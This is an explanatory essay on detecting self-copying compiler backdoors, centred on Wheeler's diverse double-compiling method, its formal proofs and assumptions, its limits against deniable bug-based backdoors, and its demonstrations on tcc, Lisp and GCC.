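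McDermott (1988), in *A Technique for Removing an Important Class of Trojan Horses from High Order Languages*, worked out the idea at the US Naval Research Laboratory. It is hard to disguise a compiler's source well enough that a backdoor won't recognize it. Scrambling every variable name would have defeated Thompson's code, but a better backdoor might search for patterns in the language's keywords, for comments, or for the compiler's name and version number. It might also count the error messages, if no other program on the system had the same number. McDermott therefore proposed a simple temporary compiler with fewer functions and large amounts of irrelevant code, which only has to work well enough to translate the real compiler once.

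He also considered how an attacker might respond:

- The attacker could look for the regular patterns that compiler-writing tools leave in the programs they generate. The defender can write the temporary compiler by hand and split it into many small files, so that no single file gives it away.
- The attacker could make the backdoor do some of the language's necessary work, so that removing it leaves no working compiler. McDermott takes this idea from Draper. The defender then has to replace the supporting code as well as the compiler.
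- The attacker could hide an ordinary virus in some other program. The virus would add the backdoor to a copy of the compiler's source, compile it and delete the copy. The backdoor would in turn restore the virus if it disappeared. The defender would have to keep all source code disguised all the time.

McDermott thought the last of these the most effective, but conceded that it goes beyond the class of attack his technique addresses. He also assumed that the compiler's source contains no backdoor, which is hard to confirm when vendors keep their source secret. He claimed only that the method makes the attacker's program larger, more likely to contain errors and easier to detect, so the outcome depends more on the skill of the two sides.

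In an earlier conference paper on the method of his dissertation, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), Wheeler objects that these proposals require every defender to recompile the compiler before using it. This is often impractical, and impossible for a user without the source. A central organisation could do the recompiling, but attackers would then target that organisation. Wheeler also notes that neither Draper nor McDermott demonstrated the technique or observed that a second compiler can be used to produce a file bit-for-bit identical to the original executable, without which third parties have nothing to check afterwards.

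This objection seems stronger than the one about inconvenience. A single user with the source and some patience might well get a clean compiler from McDermott's technique, but she couldn't tell whether it was clean. If the disguise failed, the new compiler would contain the backdoor and still satisfy c(s, x) = x. If the disguise worked, she would have a clean compiler but no evidence about the old one, which other people would still be using.

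## Diverse double-compiling: the procedure and what it proves

In 1998, the programmer Henry Spencer described in a posting of a few sentences how a second compiler can provide evidence about a suspect one. His inspiration was an exercise for finding compiler defects that McKeeman and colleagues published in 1970. Spencer never pursued the idea and, according to Wheeler, eventually forgot about it.

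Wheeler turned the posting into a full method in his 2005 conference paper. He named it diverse double-compiling (DDC), listed its assumptions informally and gave the first public demonstration. The paper covered only self-parenting compilers, where parent and child come from the same source. His 2009 dissertation removed that restriction, so the method also applies to compilers like Go's, where an earlier release builds each new one. It also gives a formal proof of the method, allows for builds on different kinds of computer, and reports tests on a deliberately corrupted compiler and on GCC.

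### Two compilations and a comparison

The auditor starts with an executable, cA, which may be corrupt, and with sA, the source code that its supplier claims it came from. The supplier also names the parent compiler, cP, and provides the parent's source code, sP. The auditor chooses a trusted compiler, cT, that can compile sP. She then takes three steps:

1. She compiles the parent's source with the trusted compiler: stage1 = c(sP, cT).
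2. She compiles the suspect compiler's source with the result: stage2 = c(sA, stage1).
3. She compares stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

If the two files are identical, and certain assumptions hold, cA corresponds to sA.

The auditor never runs cA or cP in these steps. A backdoor in the suspect therefore can't copy itself into the file used for the comparison, though it can in the regeneration check. The auditor can compute stage2 without having cA. She still needs a trustworthy program to compare the files and a trustworthy way to obtain them. Wheeler warns against using a suspect system to copy its own files, because the system could supply clean copies.

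Wheeler still recommends a regeneration check first, because DDC cannot produce a match unless the supplier's claimed build process would reproduce cA. If the check fails, the auditor needs to find the missing settings or tools before she goes on. She treats a library as part of the compiler if the compiler runs the library's code while compiling, and as source code if the compiler only copies it into its output.

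For a self-parenting compiler, sP and sA are the same source, s, and the procedure becomes

stage2 = c(s, c(s, cT))

This is the start of the compiler bootstrap test, with cT as the starting compiler b. But DDC compares executables descended from two different starting compilers, so a backdoor in one compiler doesn't automatically reach both executables. Many suppliers already run the bootstrap test, so their compilers meet many of DDC's requirements.

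### Different files that do the same job

The files stage1 and cP are both translations of sP. Since different compilers made them, they will almost certainly differ, and stage1 may be much larger or slower. But both should do what sP specifies, so they should give the same output for the same input. Given sA, the source code of a compiler, cP produces cA and stage1 produces stage2.

Wheeler illustrates this with a short C program that reads a number, adds one and prints the result. Two good C compilers will turn it into different executables. If the input is 5, both executables must print 6, because the C standard guarantees arithmetic on numbers of that size. If the input is 2,147,483,648, they may print different things, because the standard only guarantees that the type of variable the program uses can hold numbers up to 32,767. Two translations of a program therefore need not agree on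 every input, and DDC only requires them to agree on one, sA.

The trusted compiler can produce code for a different processor. Suppose sP describes a compiler that generates code for Intel's x86 processors, and cT generates code for the Motorola 68000 processor. Then stage1 runs on the 68000 but still writes x86 code, as sP specifies. The auditor can compare that code byte by byte with an x86 compiler.

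Many people wrongly think DDC requires two compilers to produce the same code from the same source. Such a method would be useless, because different compilers hardly ever do. Wheeler corrected this misunderstanding in the paper and the dissertation, and again on his web page, where he complains that "it does not sink in". A typing error in the 2005 paper may have added to the confusion. One sentence requires stage2, the suspect compiler and c(sA, cT) to be identical, but c(sA, cT) is stage1, so the sentence repeats the misunderstanding. The last item should have been c(sA, cA), the result of the regeneration check, as the figure beside it shows.

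Cox describes a different comparison in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. He compiles the source with the suspect compiler and compares that output, instead of the suspect itself, with stage2. The two comparisons are equivalent if the suspect passes the regeneration check, but can give different answers if it fails. Suppose the suspect contains a backdoor that attacks `login` but does not copy itself. The suspect then compiles its own source correctly, and its output matches stage2 despite the backdoor. Cox claims only that a match shows that the suspect inserts no backdoor when it compiles itself, which is correct. To check the suspect executable, the auditor has to compare that file with stage2.

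### Thompson's compiler put through the test

Cox did not report running DDC on Thompson's backdoored compiler, but we can predict the result from the file sizes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. The suspect, cA, is the installed 12,918-byte compiler. The compiler builds itself, so its official source file, `cc.c`, serves as both sP and sA. For cT, the auditor uses another C compiler, perhaps a simple one that generates slow code.

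She first compiles `cc.c` with cT to produce stage1, whose size is unpredictable but doesn't matter. Stage1 will probably be slow, but it contains no backdoor, because `cc.c` has none and cT does not add one. She then compiles `cc.c` again with stage1 to produce stage2. The slowness disappears because stage1 generates code as `cc.c` specifies, not as cT would. Cox's clean compilers turn `cc.c` into a 10,724-byte file, so stage2 should be identical to that file. The installed compiler is larger, so it does not match stage2, although it passed the regeneration check.

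The auditor must keep the file name `cc.c` in both compilations, because this compiler's output includes the file name and a different one would cause a mismatch even if the compiler has no backdoor.

The outcome also depends on cT. These are the predicted results for honest and corrupted compilers on each side:

| Installed compiler (cA) | Trusted compiler (cT) | Predicted stage2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
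| Clean, 10,724 bytes | Honest | 10,724 bytes | Match |
| Backdoored, 12,918 bytes | Honest | 10,724 bytes | Mismatch |
| Clean, 10,724 bytes | Inserts Thompson's backdoor | 12,918 bytes | Mismatch |
| Backdoored, 12,918 bytes | Inserts the same backdoor | 12,918 bytes | Match |

A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not which compiler is at fault. The check passes falsely only if both compilers carry the same backdoor, bit for bit, so an attacker has to corrupt cA and every compiler that anyone might use as cT. Wheeler points out that if people simply used the trusted compiler for everything, they would again depend on a single executable that nobody checks, and that this compiler may be slow, expensive or limited to a few features.

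The example assumes that the programs `cc.c` calls to finish the translation are free of backdoors, and Thompson's surviving code does not modify them. An auditor who suspected them would have to rebuild them through the trusted compiler too. Wheeler suggests counting whatever the auditor doubts as part of the suspect, up to all the software on the machine.

DDC would also catch the mistyped vertical tab. A trusted compiler that uses the correct value, 11, would put 11 into stage1, and stage1 would put 11 into stage2. The installed compiler contains 12, so the files would differ.

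### What a match proves

Wheeler's dissertation contains three proofs. Wheeler calls this the key one, and its conclusion in his notation is

```
(stage2 = cA) -> exactly_correspond(cA, sA, lsA, eArun)
```

The arrow means "implies". If stage2 and cA are identical, then cA corresponds exactly to sA. The last two terms are lsA, the language of the source code, and eArun, the environment in which cA is meant to run, including the processor and the operating system.

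The argument is easier to follow without languages and environments. Let translates(x, s) mean that compiler x translates source code s accurately, and corresponds(x, s) mean that executable x corresponds to s. The proof then has five assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| translates(cT, sP) | The trusted compiler translates the parent's source accurately | A backdoor from cT can reach stage2, and a corrupt cA with the same backdoor will match |
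| If translates(x, sP), then translates(c(sP, x), sA) | The parent's source describes a compiler that translates sA accurately | The mistranslation that sP causes can appear in both stage2 and cA, so they match although neither corresponds to sA |
| If translates(x, s), then corresponds(c(s, x), s) | Accurate translation produces an executable that corresponds to its source | Nothing connects the compilations with correspondence |
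| stage1 = c(sP, cT) | The first compilation happened as described | The second compilation may start from a planted compiler |
| stage2 = c(sA, stage1) | The second compilation happened as described | The auditor may compare cA with a planted copy of itself |

The first two assumptions imply translates(c(sP, cT), sA). Since c(sP, cT) is stage1, stage1 translates sA accurately. By the third assumption, stage2, which is c(sA, stage1), corresponds to sA. If stage2 and cA are the same file, cA also corresponds to sA.

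The proof makes no assumption about where cA came from, so the conclusion follows from a match even if the supplier lied about cA's history. The proof does require a sound comparison, and it doesn't apply if the program that compares the files always reports "identical".

The trusted compiler cT can have many defects, and even backdoors, as long as none of them affects its translation of sP. It doesn't have to support the whole language, but it must give every construct in sP the meaning that sP relies on, even where an official standard doesn't guarantee that meaning. In the C of Thompson's day, `n =+ 2` meant "add 2 to n". Today's C compilers interpret it as "set n to 2". A modern compiler might therefore translate an old source file containing this line without reporting an error, but produce a stage1 that behaves differently.

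Some compilers are written in more than one language, and the trusted compiler has to handle all of them. Wheeler mentions GNAT, an Ada compiler whose first part is in Ada and the rest in C. The source code also usually includes build instructions that name the compiler to use. The auditor has to change them to call cT, so strictly speaking she is no longer compiling the original sP. Wheeler solves this by counting the person or program that makes such changes as part of cT. This keeps the proof accurate, but the auditor then also has to trust that person or program.

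The second assumption concerns the parent's source code, sP, which is easy to overlook. An attacker could put a backdoor in sP itself, in a few lines that insert malicious code when the compiler translates sA. Both cP and stage1 would then insert that code, and the comparison would still succeed. The auditor must therefore review sP as well as sA. If they are two versions of the same compiler, she can read one in full and only the changes in the other. If the compiler is self-parenting, there is only one source to read.

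### Why an honest compiler has to match

This proof would be of little use if honest compilers usually failed the comparison. Wheeler therefore also proved that in ordinary, honest circumstances

cA = stage2

This needs nine assumptions. Four of them also appear in the proof that a match implies correspondence: that cT translates sP accurately, that accurate translation gives correspondence, and the descriptions of the two compilations. Without the accurate translation of sP, stage1 may behave differently from cP, and an honest cA can fail to match. The other five are new:

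| New assumption | Meaning | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| cA = c(sA, cP) | The supplier built the suspect from the stated source with the stated parent | Someone may have replaced the file, or the supplier may have used other settings |
| corresponds(cP, sP) | The parent's executable does what its source specifies | The parent may contain a backdoor and have passed it on |
| sP is portable and deterministic when it compiles sA | The result doesn't depend on chance or on the computer used | Two honest builds can produce different files |
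| Two executables that correspond to such a source give the same output for that input | This is what "portable and deterministic" means in the proof | Nothing connects the output of stage1 with that of cP |
| Compiling means running the compiler, converting its text to the target computer's format and keeping only the executable | This defines which output counts | Warnings or differences in text format can count as a mismatch |

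The last row is necessary because Unix marks the end of a line with the number 10, while Windows uses 13 followed by 10. If the two builds run on different systems, the auditor has to allow for this difference.

Because cT translates sP accurately, stage1 corresponds to sP, and by assumption so does cP. Because sP is portable and deterministic when it compiles sA, stage1 and cP produce the same output from sA. The output of stage1 is stage2 and the output of cP is cA, so the two are identical.

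Only sP has to be deterministic, and only when it compiles sA. The trusted compiler can produce a different stage1 every time, as long as each version behaves as sP specifies. A compiler built from sP may use random numbers or parallel processes internally, provided its output stays the same. Common obstacles to identical output, such as dates embedded in files, arise in any attempt to repeat a build exactly.

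If all nine assumptions are true, the files match, so a mismatch means at least one assumption is false. The proof doesn't identify which. The cause may be a trusting-trust backdoor in the parent, the wrong version of the source, or a defect in cT. The auditor has to gather other evidence, and the regeneration check is a good place to start. If cA fails that too, she should first suspect missing build information. If it passes, as Thompson's compiler does, that explanation is much less likely. She can then repeat DDC with another trusted compiler and see whether she gets the same stage2.

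A mismatch doesn't prove that cA fails to correspond to sA. Wheeler gives the example of adding unused data to the end of an executable, or instructions that do nothing. The file then differs from stage2 but behaves the same. A supplier might also have built cA with a different, honest compiler and reported the wrong parent. DDC is therefore stricter than necessary, but it errs in the safer direction. An honest supplier who fails can correct the records and try again.

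DDC also works if an ancestor of the suspect corrupted its output only at random. The files differ if the corruption reached cA and match otherwise.

### When the parent has a parent

Among the assumptions behind an honest match, corresponds(cP, sP) is awkward because it requires an auditor to know something about an executable that she may not have. Usually, though, another compiler built the parent. Wheeler calls this grandparent compiler cGP and derives the assumption from two others:

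cP = c(sP, cGP)

translates(cGP, sP)

If the grandparent translated sP accurately, and cP is the result, then cP corresponds to sP by the same rule about accurate translation used in the other two proofs. If translates(cGP, sP) is false, the grandparent may have put a backdoor into the parent. If cP = c(sP, cGP) is false, someone may have replaced the parent after it was built, and the grandparent's accuracy would not show that the replacement corresponds to sP.

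The grandparent therefore does the same job in the supplier's build as cT does in the auditor's. Each compiles sP, and the resulting compiler then compiles sA. Wheeler kept this proof separate because some compilers have no grandparent. For example, someone might have translated sP by hand into machine code, and the auditor might have other reasons to believe that the translation was correct.

An auditor can trust a match without either assumption about the grandparent. Those assumptions help explain why an honest supplier's compiler should pass the test, so an auditor who gets a mismatch can also investigate the grandparent.

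### How reliable the proofs are

Wheeler first wrote his proofs by hand, but found them very hard to check, especially after he added different environments for the different builds. He then used the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a program for constructing proofs, but this required a lot of manual work. The final versions come from prover9, a simpler program that searches for a proof automatically by assuming the conclusion is false and looking for a contradiction. The proofs are short, with 19 numbered lines for the proof that a match implies correspondence, 30 for the proof that honest builds match, and 10 for the one about the grandparent.

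A defect in prover9 could produce a faulty proof, so Wheeler checked every proof with a separate program, ivy. Ivy only checks the steps of a proof, and its developers used the theorem prover ACL2 to show that its checking method is sound. Wheeler, several colleagues and his dissertation committee also reviewed the proofs by hand.

A correct proof can be worthless if its assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Wheeler therefore used a third program, mace4, to look for an example in which all of a proof's assumptions are true. It found one for each proof, so none of the three sets of assumptions is contradictory.

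These checks are strong evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The evidence that the assumptions describe real compilers well is weaker. For that, Wheeler relies on peer review of the 2005 paper, the absence of any refutation, and the agreement of his practical demonstrations with the proofs. However, the assumptions are few and short enough for readers to judge for themselves. Wheeler's list of corrections, *Dissertation Errata for “Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling”* (2019), includes small mistakes in notation and wording in the chapter on the proofs, but changes no assumption or proof step.

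An attacker can get a corrupt compiler past the check only by making at least one of the match proof's assumptions false or by interfering with the comparison. The most obvious target is cT, but the auditor can choose it after the attack and keep her choice secret.

### What a match does not show

A match doesn't show that the source code is harmless. If the source contains a backdoor, the executable will contain it too, and the files will match. Legitimate suppliers can also include things that users don't expect. In 2016 people discovered that Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2 was inserting telemetry calls, which report on how a program runs, into the programs it compiled. Wheeler says that DDC could not typically detect such additions. After a match, an auditor still has to read the source code but no longer has to read the machine code.

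A match also applies only to the file the auditor tested. An attacker could give someone else a different executable under the same name. Auditors can publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that other users can check their copies.

Reading the source may not be enough if an attacker has written it to mislead. Wheeler calls this "maliciously misleading code", and many programmers now call it underhanded code. In 2003 someone tried to add two lines to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that used `=` where a reader would expect `==`. In C, `==` compares two values, while `=` replaces the first with the second, so what looked like a test changed a value. The developers' version-control tools flagged a discrepancy, and the developers then recognised the attack. Competitions such as the Underhanded C Contest encourage people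 to write such code. DDC would confirm only that a compiler had translated it faithfully.

A more difficult problem arises when the compiler is honest but has a bug. Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr showed in *Deniable Backdoors Using Compiler Bugs* (2015) how an attacker can exploit one. The attacker finds a case that the compiler translates wrongly, either from public bug reports or by testing the compiler with large numbers of generated programs. He then contributes harmless-looking code that triggers the bug to another program, which has a backdoor once it is compiled. According to Wheeler, the paper's example was `sudo`, a Unix program that lets approved users run commands as the administrator.

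Nobody has tampered with the compiler here, so its executable corresponds to its source, including the bug, and passes DDC. The source code of `sudo` contains no backdoor for a reviewer to find, and anyone who recompiles it with the same compiler gets the same faulty executable. Regehr notes that the attacker can also deny bad intent, because the `sudo` code is correct and the bug is in the compiler.

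An attacker could use the same trick against a compiler. Suppose sP has a bug, and the attacker writes a harmless-looking passage in sA that triggers it and leaves a backdoor in cA. The auditor's stage1 is an accurate translation of sP, so it has the same bug and puts the same backdoor into stage2, and the files match. The match proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that sP describes a compiler that translates sA accurately. Wheeler's proof that honest builds match doesn't need this assumption, and he notes that stage2 and cA will share the same defect when it is false. That seems acceptable for accidental defects, which DDC was never meant to find, but a deliberate backdoor of this kind could pass both source review and DDC.

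Such backdoors are much more fragile than Thompson's, because they stop working when someone fixes the compiler bug or rewrites the code that triggers it. Regehr advises compiler developers to fix known mistranslations quickly and to search for others with automated tests. He also suggests that open-source maintainers distrust unnecessarily complicated contributions and consider rewriting them. Wheeler thinks removing bugs from widely used compilers may be the best short-term approach. As the remaining bugs become harder to trigger, attackers will need stranger code, which reviewers will be more likely to notice.

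## How independent the second compiler must be, and where the method has been used

The second compiler can be slow, defective or even malicious, as long as it translates the parent's source accurately. For example, an auditor can still test GCC with a compiler that adds a secret password to banking software. Wheeler expects any defect that affects the test to cause a mismatch, which would waste the auditor's time but not mislead her.

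The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), on his blog Schneier on Security, that the second compiler can be malicious as long as it is malicious in a different way. The auditor has to be able to trust one of the two compilers, he added, but "you don't have to know beforehand which one you must trust".

Anyone using diverse double-compiling (DDC) needs some reason to believe that the suspect compiler and the second compiler don't share a backdoor. A formal proof that the second compiler's executable is correct would be a very good reason, but such proofs are difficult for compilers used in industry. The user could also apply DDC to the second compiler, but that requires a third, and so on until they reach a compiler they trust for other reasons or return to one they have already used. Wheeler therefore recommends choosing a second compiler that differs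 from the suspect in as many ways as possible, which is often much less work than a proof.

### Origin, age, platform and text

The two compilers should share little or no source code. Ideally, no version of the suspect or its parent should ever have compiled any version of the second compiler, including the first. If GCC built that first version, a backdoor in GCC could have inserted code that recognizes GCC's source and puts the backdoor back when compiling it. Wheeler thinks such an attack would be difficult, because developers usually build the first version of a compiler before an attacker has heard of it. The routines that read and write files would be one practical place to hide the code, but programmers are more likely to examine the machine code of those routines, for instance to make them faster.

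Readers of Schneier on Security raised the same problem within hours. One asked what would happen if the same compiler had built both compilers long ago, and pointed out that new compilers often begin this way. Another thought the victim of such a sophisticated attack might have trouble finding an independent compiler at all. These objections seem better than those from readers who thought the two compilers had to produce the same code. Few pairs of modern compilers are likely to meet Wheeler's ideal. Even the Go compilers descend from a C compiler.

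An old compiler is a good check on a newer one because its developers could hardly have included a trigger for a program that didn't exist yet. An attacker could get around this only by knowing the old compiler's triggers and writing the new compiler's source to fit them. A new compiler gives less assurance about an old one, since its developers could have studied the old one. The auditor must also confirm that the old compiler really is old. Wheeler suggests using protected copies of the original disks or tapes, comparing copies that different people have kept, and checking them with more than one kind of cryptographic hash. An earlier release of the suspect compiler can serve as the second compiler, but the test is then weaker because someone may have corrupted a common ancestor.

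Running the test on a different processor and operating system guards against backdoors in the programs around the compiler, and against payloads that work on only one kind of machine. An emulator, a program that imitates another computer, gives some of the same protection. The test machine should run nothing else and have little or no network access.

The auditor can also disguise the source code, as Draper and McDermott proposed. Wheeler counts the disguising program as part of the trusted compiler, so the compiler that translates the disguised source could even be the suspect. Wheeler's method gives the auditor a file, stage2, to compare with the suspect, which McDermott's technique does not. If the suspect is corrupt and the disguise works, stage2 will differ from the suspect. If the disguise fails, the backdoor can reach stage2 and produce a false match, so the auditor can trust a match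 only as far as she trusts the disguise.

### The defender chooses last

The auditor can choose the second compiler after the attack and keep her choice secret, so an attacker can be sure of avoiding detection only by corrupting every compiler she might use. She can also write her own compiler for the check and keep it simple, because a simple one is easier to prove correct.

Each corrupted compiler must copy its own backdoor, and because auditors can use any of the compilers to check any other, each must also recognise all the others. Five compilers make 25 combinations of translator and source code, and in each one the corrupted translator must have exactly the same effect as the others, or the files will differ. Wheeler points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to protect many components and the attacker needs only one or a few.

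The auditor's advantage shrinks when few existing compilers can handle the suspect compiler's source, because an attacker can more easily guess which one the auditor will use. Wheeler suggests that the auditor can then extend an existing compiler, convert the source into a form that another compiler accepts, or write a new compiler that only has to translate this one program. Compiler developers can help by writing their compilers in a small, standard part of the language.

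### Programs that fail together

N-version programming tries to gain reliability from separately written programs. Several teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and when the answers differ it takes the majority's. This depends on the teams making different mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested this assumption with a million inputs, equivalent to about twenty years of operation. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it than if the failures had been independent. Different programmers may go wrong in the same places because some parts of a specification are unusually hard.

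Jeff Offutt, a member of Wheeler's dissertation committee, asked how DDC differed from N-version programming, since both rely on separately written programs. Wheeler recalls on his web page that another member, Paul Ammann, turned out to have been involved in the experiment.

Wheeler answers that Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers working to the same specification would make the same accidental errors. An auditor using DDC is looking for a compiler that someone deliberately built to a different specification, so that it translates most programs accurately and a few falsely. Nobody writes a self-copying backdoor by accident, and two compilers would not accidentally contain the same one. DDC also has only one relevant input, the pair of source files sP and sA, whereas Knight and Leveson's experiment used a million.

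Wheeler concedes that DDC would miss an error if both compilers accidentally mistranslated the source in the same way. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that such shared errors are somewhat more likely than they would be if the compilers failed independently. Wheeler thinks they are rare in mature compilers, which have to pass large test suites and usually compile themselves as one of the tests. He adds that DDC is not meant to find accidental errors.

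This deals with accidents, but his reply about deliberate changes is weaker. He writes that the trusted compiler is extremely unlikely to contain the same backdoor "by definition", because "trusted" means that the auditor has justified confidence about this. But the objection is that this confidence may not be justified. One attacker can corrupt two compilers on purpose, or corrupt a single ancestor of both. Having only one relevant input doesn't help either, since the attacker aimed the backdoor at that input. The value of a match therefore depends on how likely the two compilers are to share an attacker or a corrupted ancestor, which Knight and Leveson's experiment doesn't estimate.

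### What a match is worth

To illustrate how much the second compiler's independence matters, suppose that 1 percent of suspect compilers are corrupt and that clean ones always match. Out of a million audits, 990,000 involve clean compilers and end in a match. The other 10,000 involve corrupt compilers, which match only if the second compiler puts the same corruption into stage2.

| Chance that the second compiler shares the corruption | False matches | All matches | Chance that a compiler that matched is corrupt |
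|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 | 990,100 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 30 percent | 3,000 | 993,000 | About 1 in 330 |
| 100 percent | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |

If s is the chance in the left-hand column, the chance on the right is 0.01s / (0.01s + 0.99). In the bottom row the second compiler always shares the corruption, as it would if the auditor used the suspect's own executable. She then learns nothing from the test, just as with a regeneration check. In the middle row she learns about thirty times less than in the top row, although the procedure and the result look the same to her.

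Repeating the test with a third compiler helps to the extent that it and the second compiler fail independently. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of sharing the corruption. If these chances are independent, the second test reduces the false matches from 3,000 to 900, and the chance that a compiler that passed both tests is corrupt falls to about 1 in 1,100. But if the third compiler shares the corruption in nine out of ten cases where the second does, 2,700 false matches remain, and the chance is about 1 in 370.

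### Wheeler's demonstrations

When the idea of DDC came up on the GCC developers' mailing list in 2004, the year before Wheeler's first demonstration, one participant wrote, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it."

Wheeler tried DDC on the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), which was small, fast and free to modify. He used GCC 3.4.3 to build tcc 0.9.20, then built versions 0.9.21 and 0.9.22 in turn, having each version compile itself. He treated the final executable as the suspect and used GCC 3.4.3 as the trusted compiler. The regeneration check succeeded, but the DDC result did not match the suspect executable.

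After a laborious search he found two causes, both defects in tcc. An x86 instruction can store a constant between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four. To find out whether a constant fits, tcc cuts it down to one byte, expands it again and checks whether it has changed. For example, the processor stores −36 in four bytes as 4,294,967,260, and the lowest of those bytes is 220. Expanding this byte correctly gives −36 again, so the short form can be used. But tcc 0.9.22 mistranslated this kind of comparison, leaving out the step that restores the minus sign. As a result, a tcc compiled by GCC did the check correctly and wrote a three-byte instruction, while a tcc compiled by tcc compared −36 with 220 and wrote a six-byte instruction that did the same thing. Bellard's project had already listed the defect among its known problems.

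The other defect affected a type of number that takes up ten bytes but that tcc stores in twelve. Because tcc never set the last two bytes, their contents depended on what happened to be in memory. For the number zero, a tcc built by GCC wrote eleven zero bytes followed by 201, and a tcc built by tcc wrote twelve zero bytes.

Wheeler changed both passages in tcc's source, repeated the process, and got identical files. He then extended the result to the unmodified version 0.9.22 by treating it as the release after his own. He read the few differences between the two sources, found nothing malicious, and compiled once more.

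Both executables in this comparison depended on GCC, because it had also built the first tcc in the chain. If GCC had contained a backdoor aimed at tcc, both executables could have received it and matched. The experiment showed that the procedure works on a real compiler and can expose ordinary defects that the regeneration check misses, but it was a weak test of whether anyone had tampered with tcc.

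For his dissertation, Wheeler also used a compiler known to be corrupt. Goerigk, who proved that a corrupt compiler can pass the bootstrap test, had written a correct Lisp compiler and a corrupted version of it. Wheeler converted both to Common Lisp, a more widely used dialect. The two compilers produced identical code for a factorial function, and each reproduced itself from the correct source. They differed on a small program called `login`, which should return "This is the CORRECT login". The corrupted compiler made it return "INCORRECT" instead.

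Wheeler used GNU clisp, another Lisp system, as the trusted compiler, and stage2 matched the correct twin but not the corrupted one. The difference was easy to interpret because an 8-line passage in the clean compiler had become 277 lines in the corrupted one, including the text of `login` and complete copies of the compiler's source. The backdoor copied itself much as Thompson's did, with the number 2000 as the placeholder. Where the code needed that number for another purpose, it calculated 1999 + 1. This is the only one of Wheeler's demonstrations that involves a real self-copying backdoor, though it was a toy and he knew about it in advance.

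The last demonstration was meant to show that DDC works on a large industrial compiler. Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried to check the GCC executables in Fedora, a version of Linux, but failed even with help from Jakub Jelinek at Red Hat, because Fedora hadn't recorded everything needed to rebuild them. Wheeler therefore built his own suspect from the source of GCC 3.0.4, using Fedora's newer GCC as the grandparent, and chose Intel's C compiler, icc 11.0, as the trusted compiler. He used this old version of GCC because icc could not easily compile GCC 3.4.4, 4.0.4 or 4.1.2.

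Several things got in the way:

- GCC's executable contained the name of the directory in which Wheeler had built it, so he had to use the same directory name both times.
- The build instructions used an outdated form of the Unix command `tail`, which current versions misinterpret, so he had to switch `tail` back to its old behaviour.
- GCC builds itself in stages, each of which should recompile everything. In fact the build process copied one library from the first stage to the second, so the finished executable was a mixture of two compilers' work. Wheeler found this only after an extremely time-consuming search, and had to change the build process.

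After that, all seven files that make up the C compiler matched, including the main program of 6,247,750 bytes. The test did not cover the assembler, the linker or the operating system.

Wheeler gives two reasons to think that icc and GCC don't share a backdoor. They come from separate organisations, and Intel would have risked a lawsuit if it had copied much of GCC's code into a proprietary product. Neither reason concerns which compiler Intel used to build icc. Wheeler says that icc's trustworthiness didn't matter here, because he only wanted to show that the method could handle GCC.

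| Compiler tested | Trusted compiler | First comparison | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcc 0.9.22 | GCC 3.4.3 | Different, because of two defects in tcc | Identical |
| Correct Lisp compiler | GNU clisp | Identical | None needed |
| Corrupted Lisp compiler | GNU clisp | Different, because of the backdoor | None needed |
| GCC 3.0.4 | Intel icc 11.0 | Different, because of the build process | Identical |

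Both of the real compilers failed at first for reasons unrelated to an attack, so a mismatch alone can be weak evidence of one. Suppose again that 1 percent of suspects are corrupt and that the second compiler shares the corruption 1 percent of the time, but that half of all clean compilers fail the first comparison because of poor records or small defects. A mismatch then raises the chance of corruption from 1 percent to only about 2 percent. The Lisp example gave clear evidence because Wheeler could read the differences. In a compiler of several million bytes, interpreting a difference can take far longer than running the test.

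### Uses by other people

In December 2019 Reproducible Builds (2019), a project that helps people rebuild software and get identical files, announced a result from its meeting in Marrakesh. Three free software distributions, GNU Guix, Nix and Debian, had each compiled GNU Mes, a small C compiler and Scheme interpreter from which Guix builds the rest of its system. Each used a different major version of GCC, then used the resulting Mes to compile Mes again. The three final files were bit-for-bit identical. Later work that started with the compiler tcc instead of GCC produced the same file.

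The following October, Wheeler (2020) confirmed in *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!* that this counted as DDC, but said the compilers were not as diverse as one might like. He gives the details on his web page and says there that he believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use of the method on an executable, apart from his own uses. All three distributions used GCC and shared components such as the Linux kernel and the standard C library, though in different versions. A backdoor that entered GCC early enough could have been in all three versions, so this is closer to the case where a further compiler shares the corruption nine times out of ten. The run with tcc adds more evidence, unless GCC built that copy of tcc, as it probably did if nobody took care to avoid it.

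Developers have found the method hard to make routine. *Diverse Double-Compiling, --with-c-toolchain and trusting trust* (zimoun, October 2020) describes an attempt to check tcc in Guix by compiling it with both GCC and Clang, an unrelated C compiler. The attempt failed, apparently because of a difficulty with Guix's commands rather than with either compiler. Three years later, in *GNU Mes 0.25 released*, the developer Vagrant Cascadian still described a build process that includes DDC as something to look forward to "with a long view".

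Students have used or studied DDC as a defence against attacks they wrote themselves. Skrimstad (2018) built a self-copying backdoor for the Go compiler in a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, and discussed how DDC can detect such attacks. In the slides for a talk that September, Skrimstad explained that confidence in a program grows when several trusted paths lead to it. This reasoning supports repeating the test, but it assumes that the paths are separate. Rosencrantz's thesis used DDC to defend against its own Bitcoin attack.

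### Second compilers written by AI

The main practical obstacle to DDC has often been the lack of a suitable second compiler, which takes a long time to write by hand. AI could shorten this work. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a C compiler written by its AI. A compiler like this might be a poor choice for everyday work but still be useful for DDC, where it has to translate only one program correctly.

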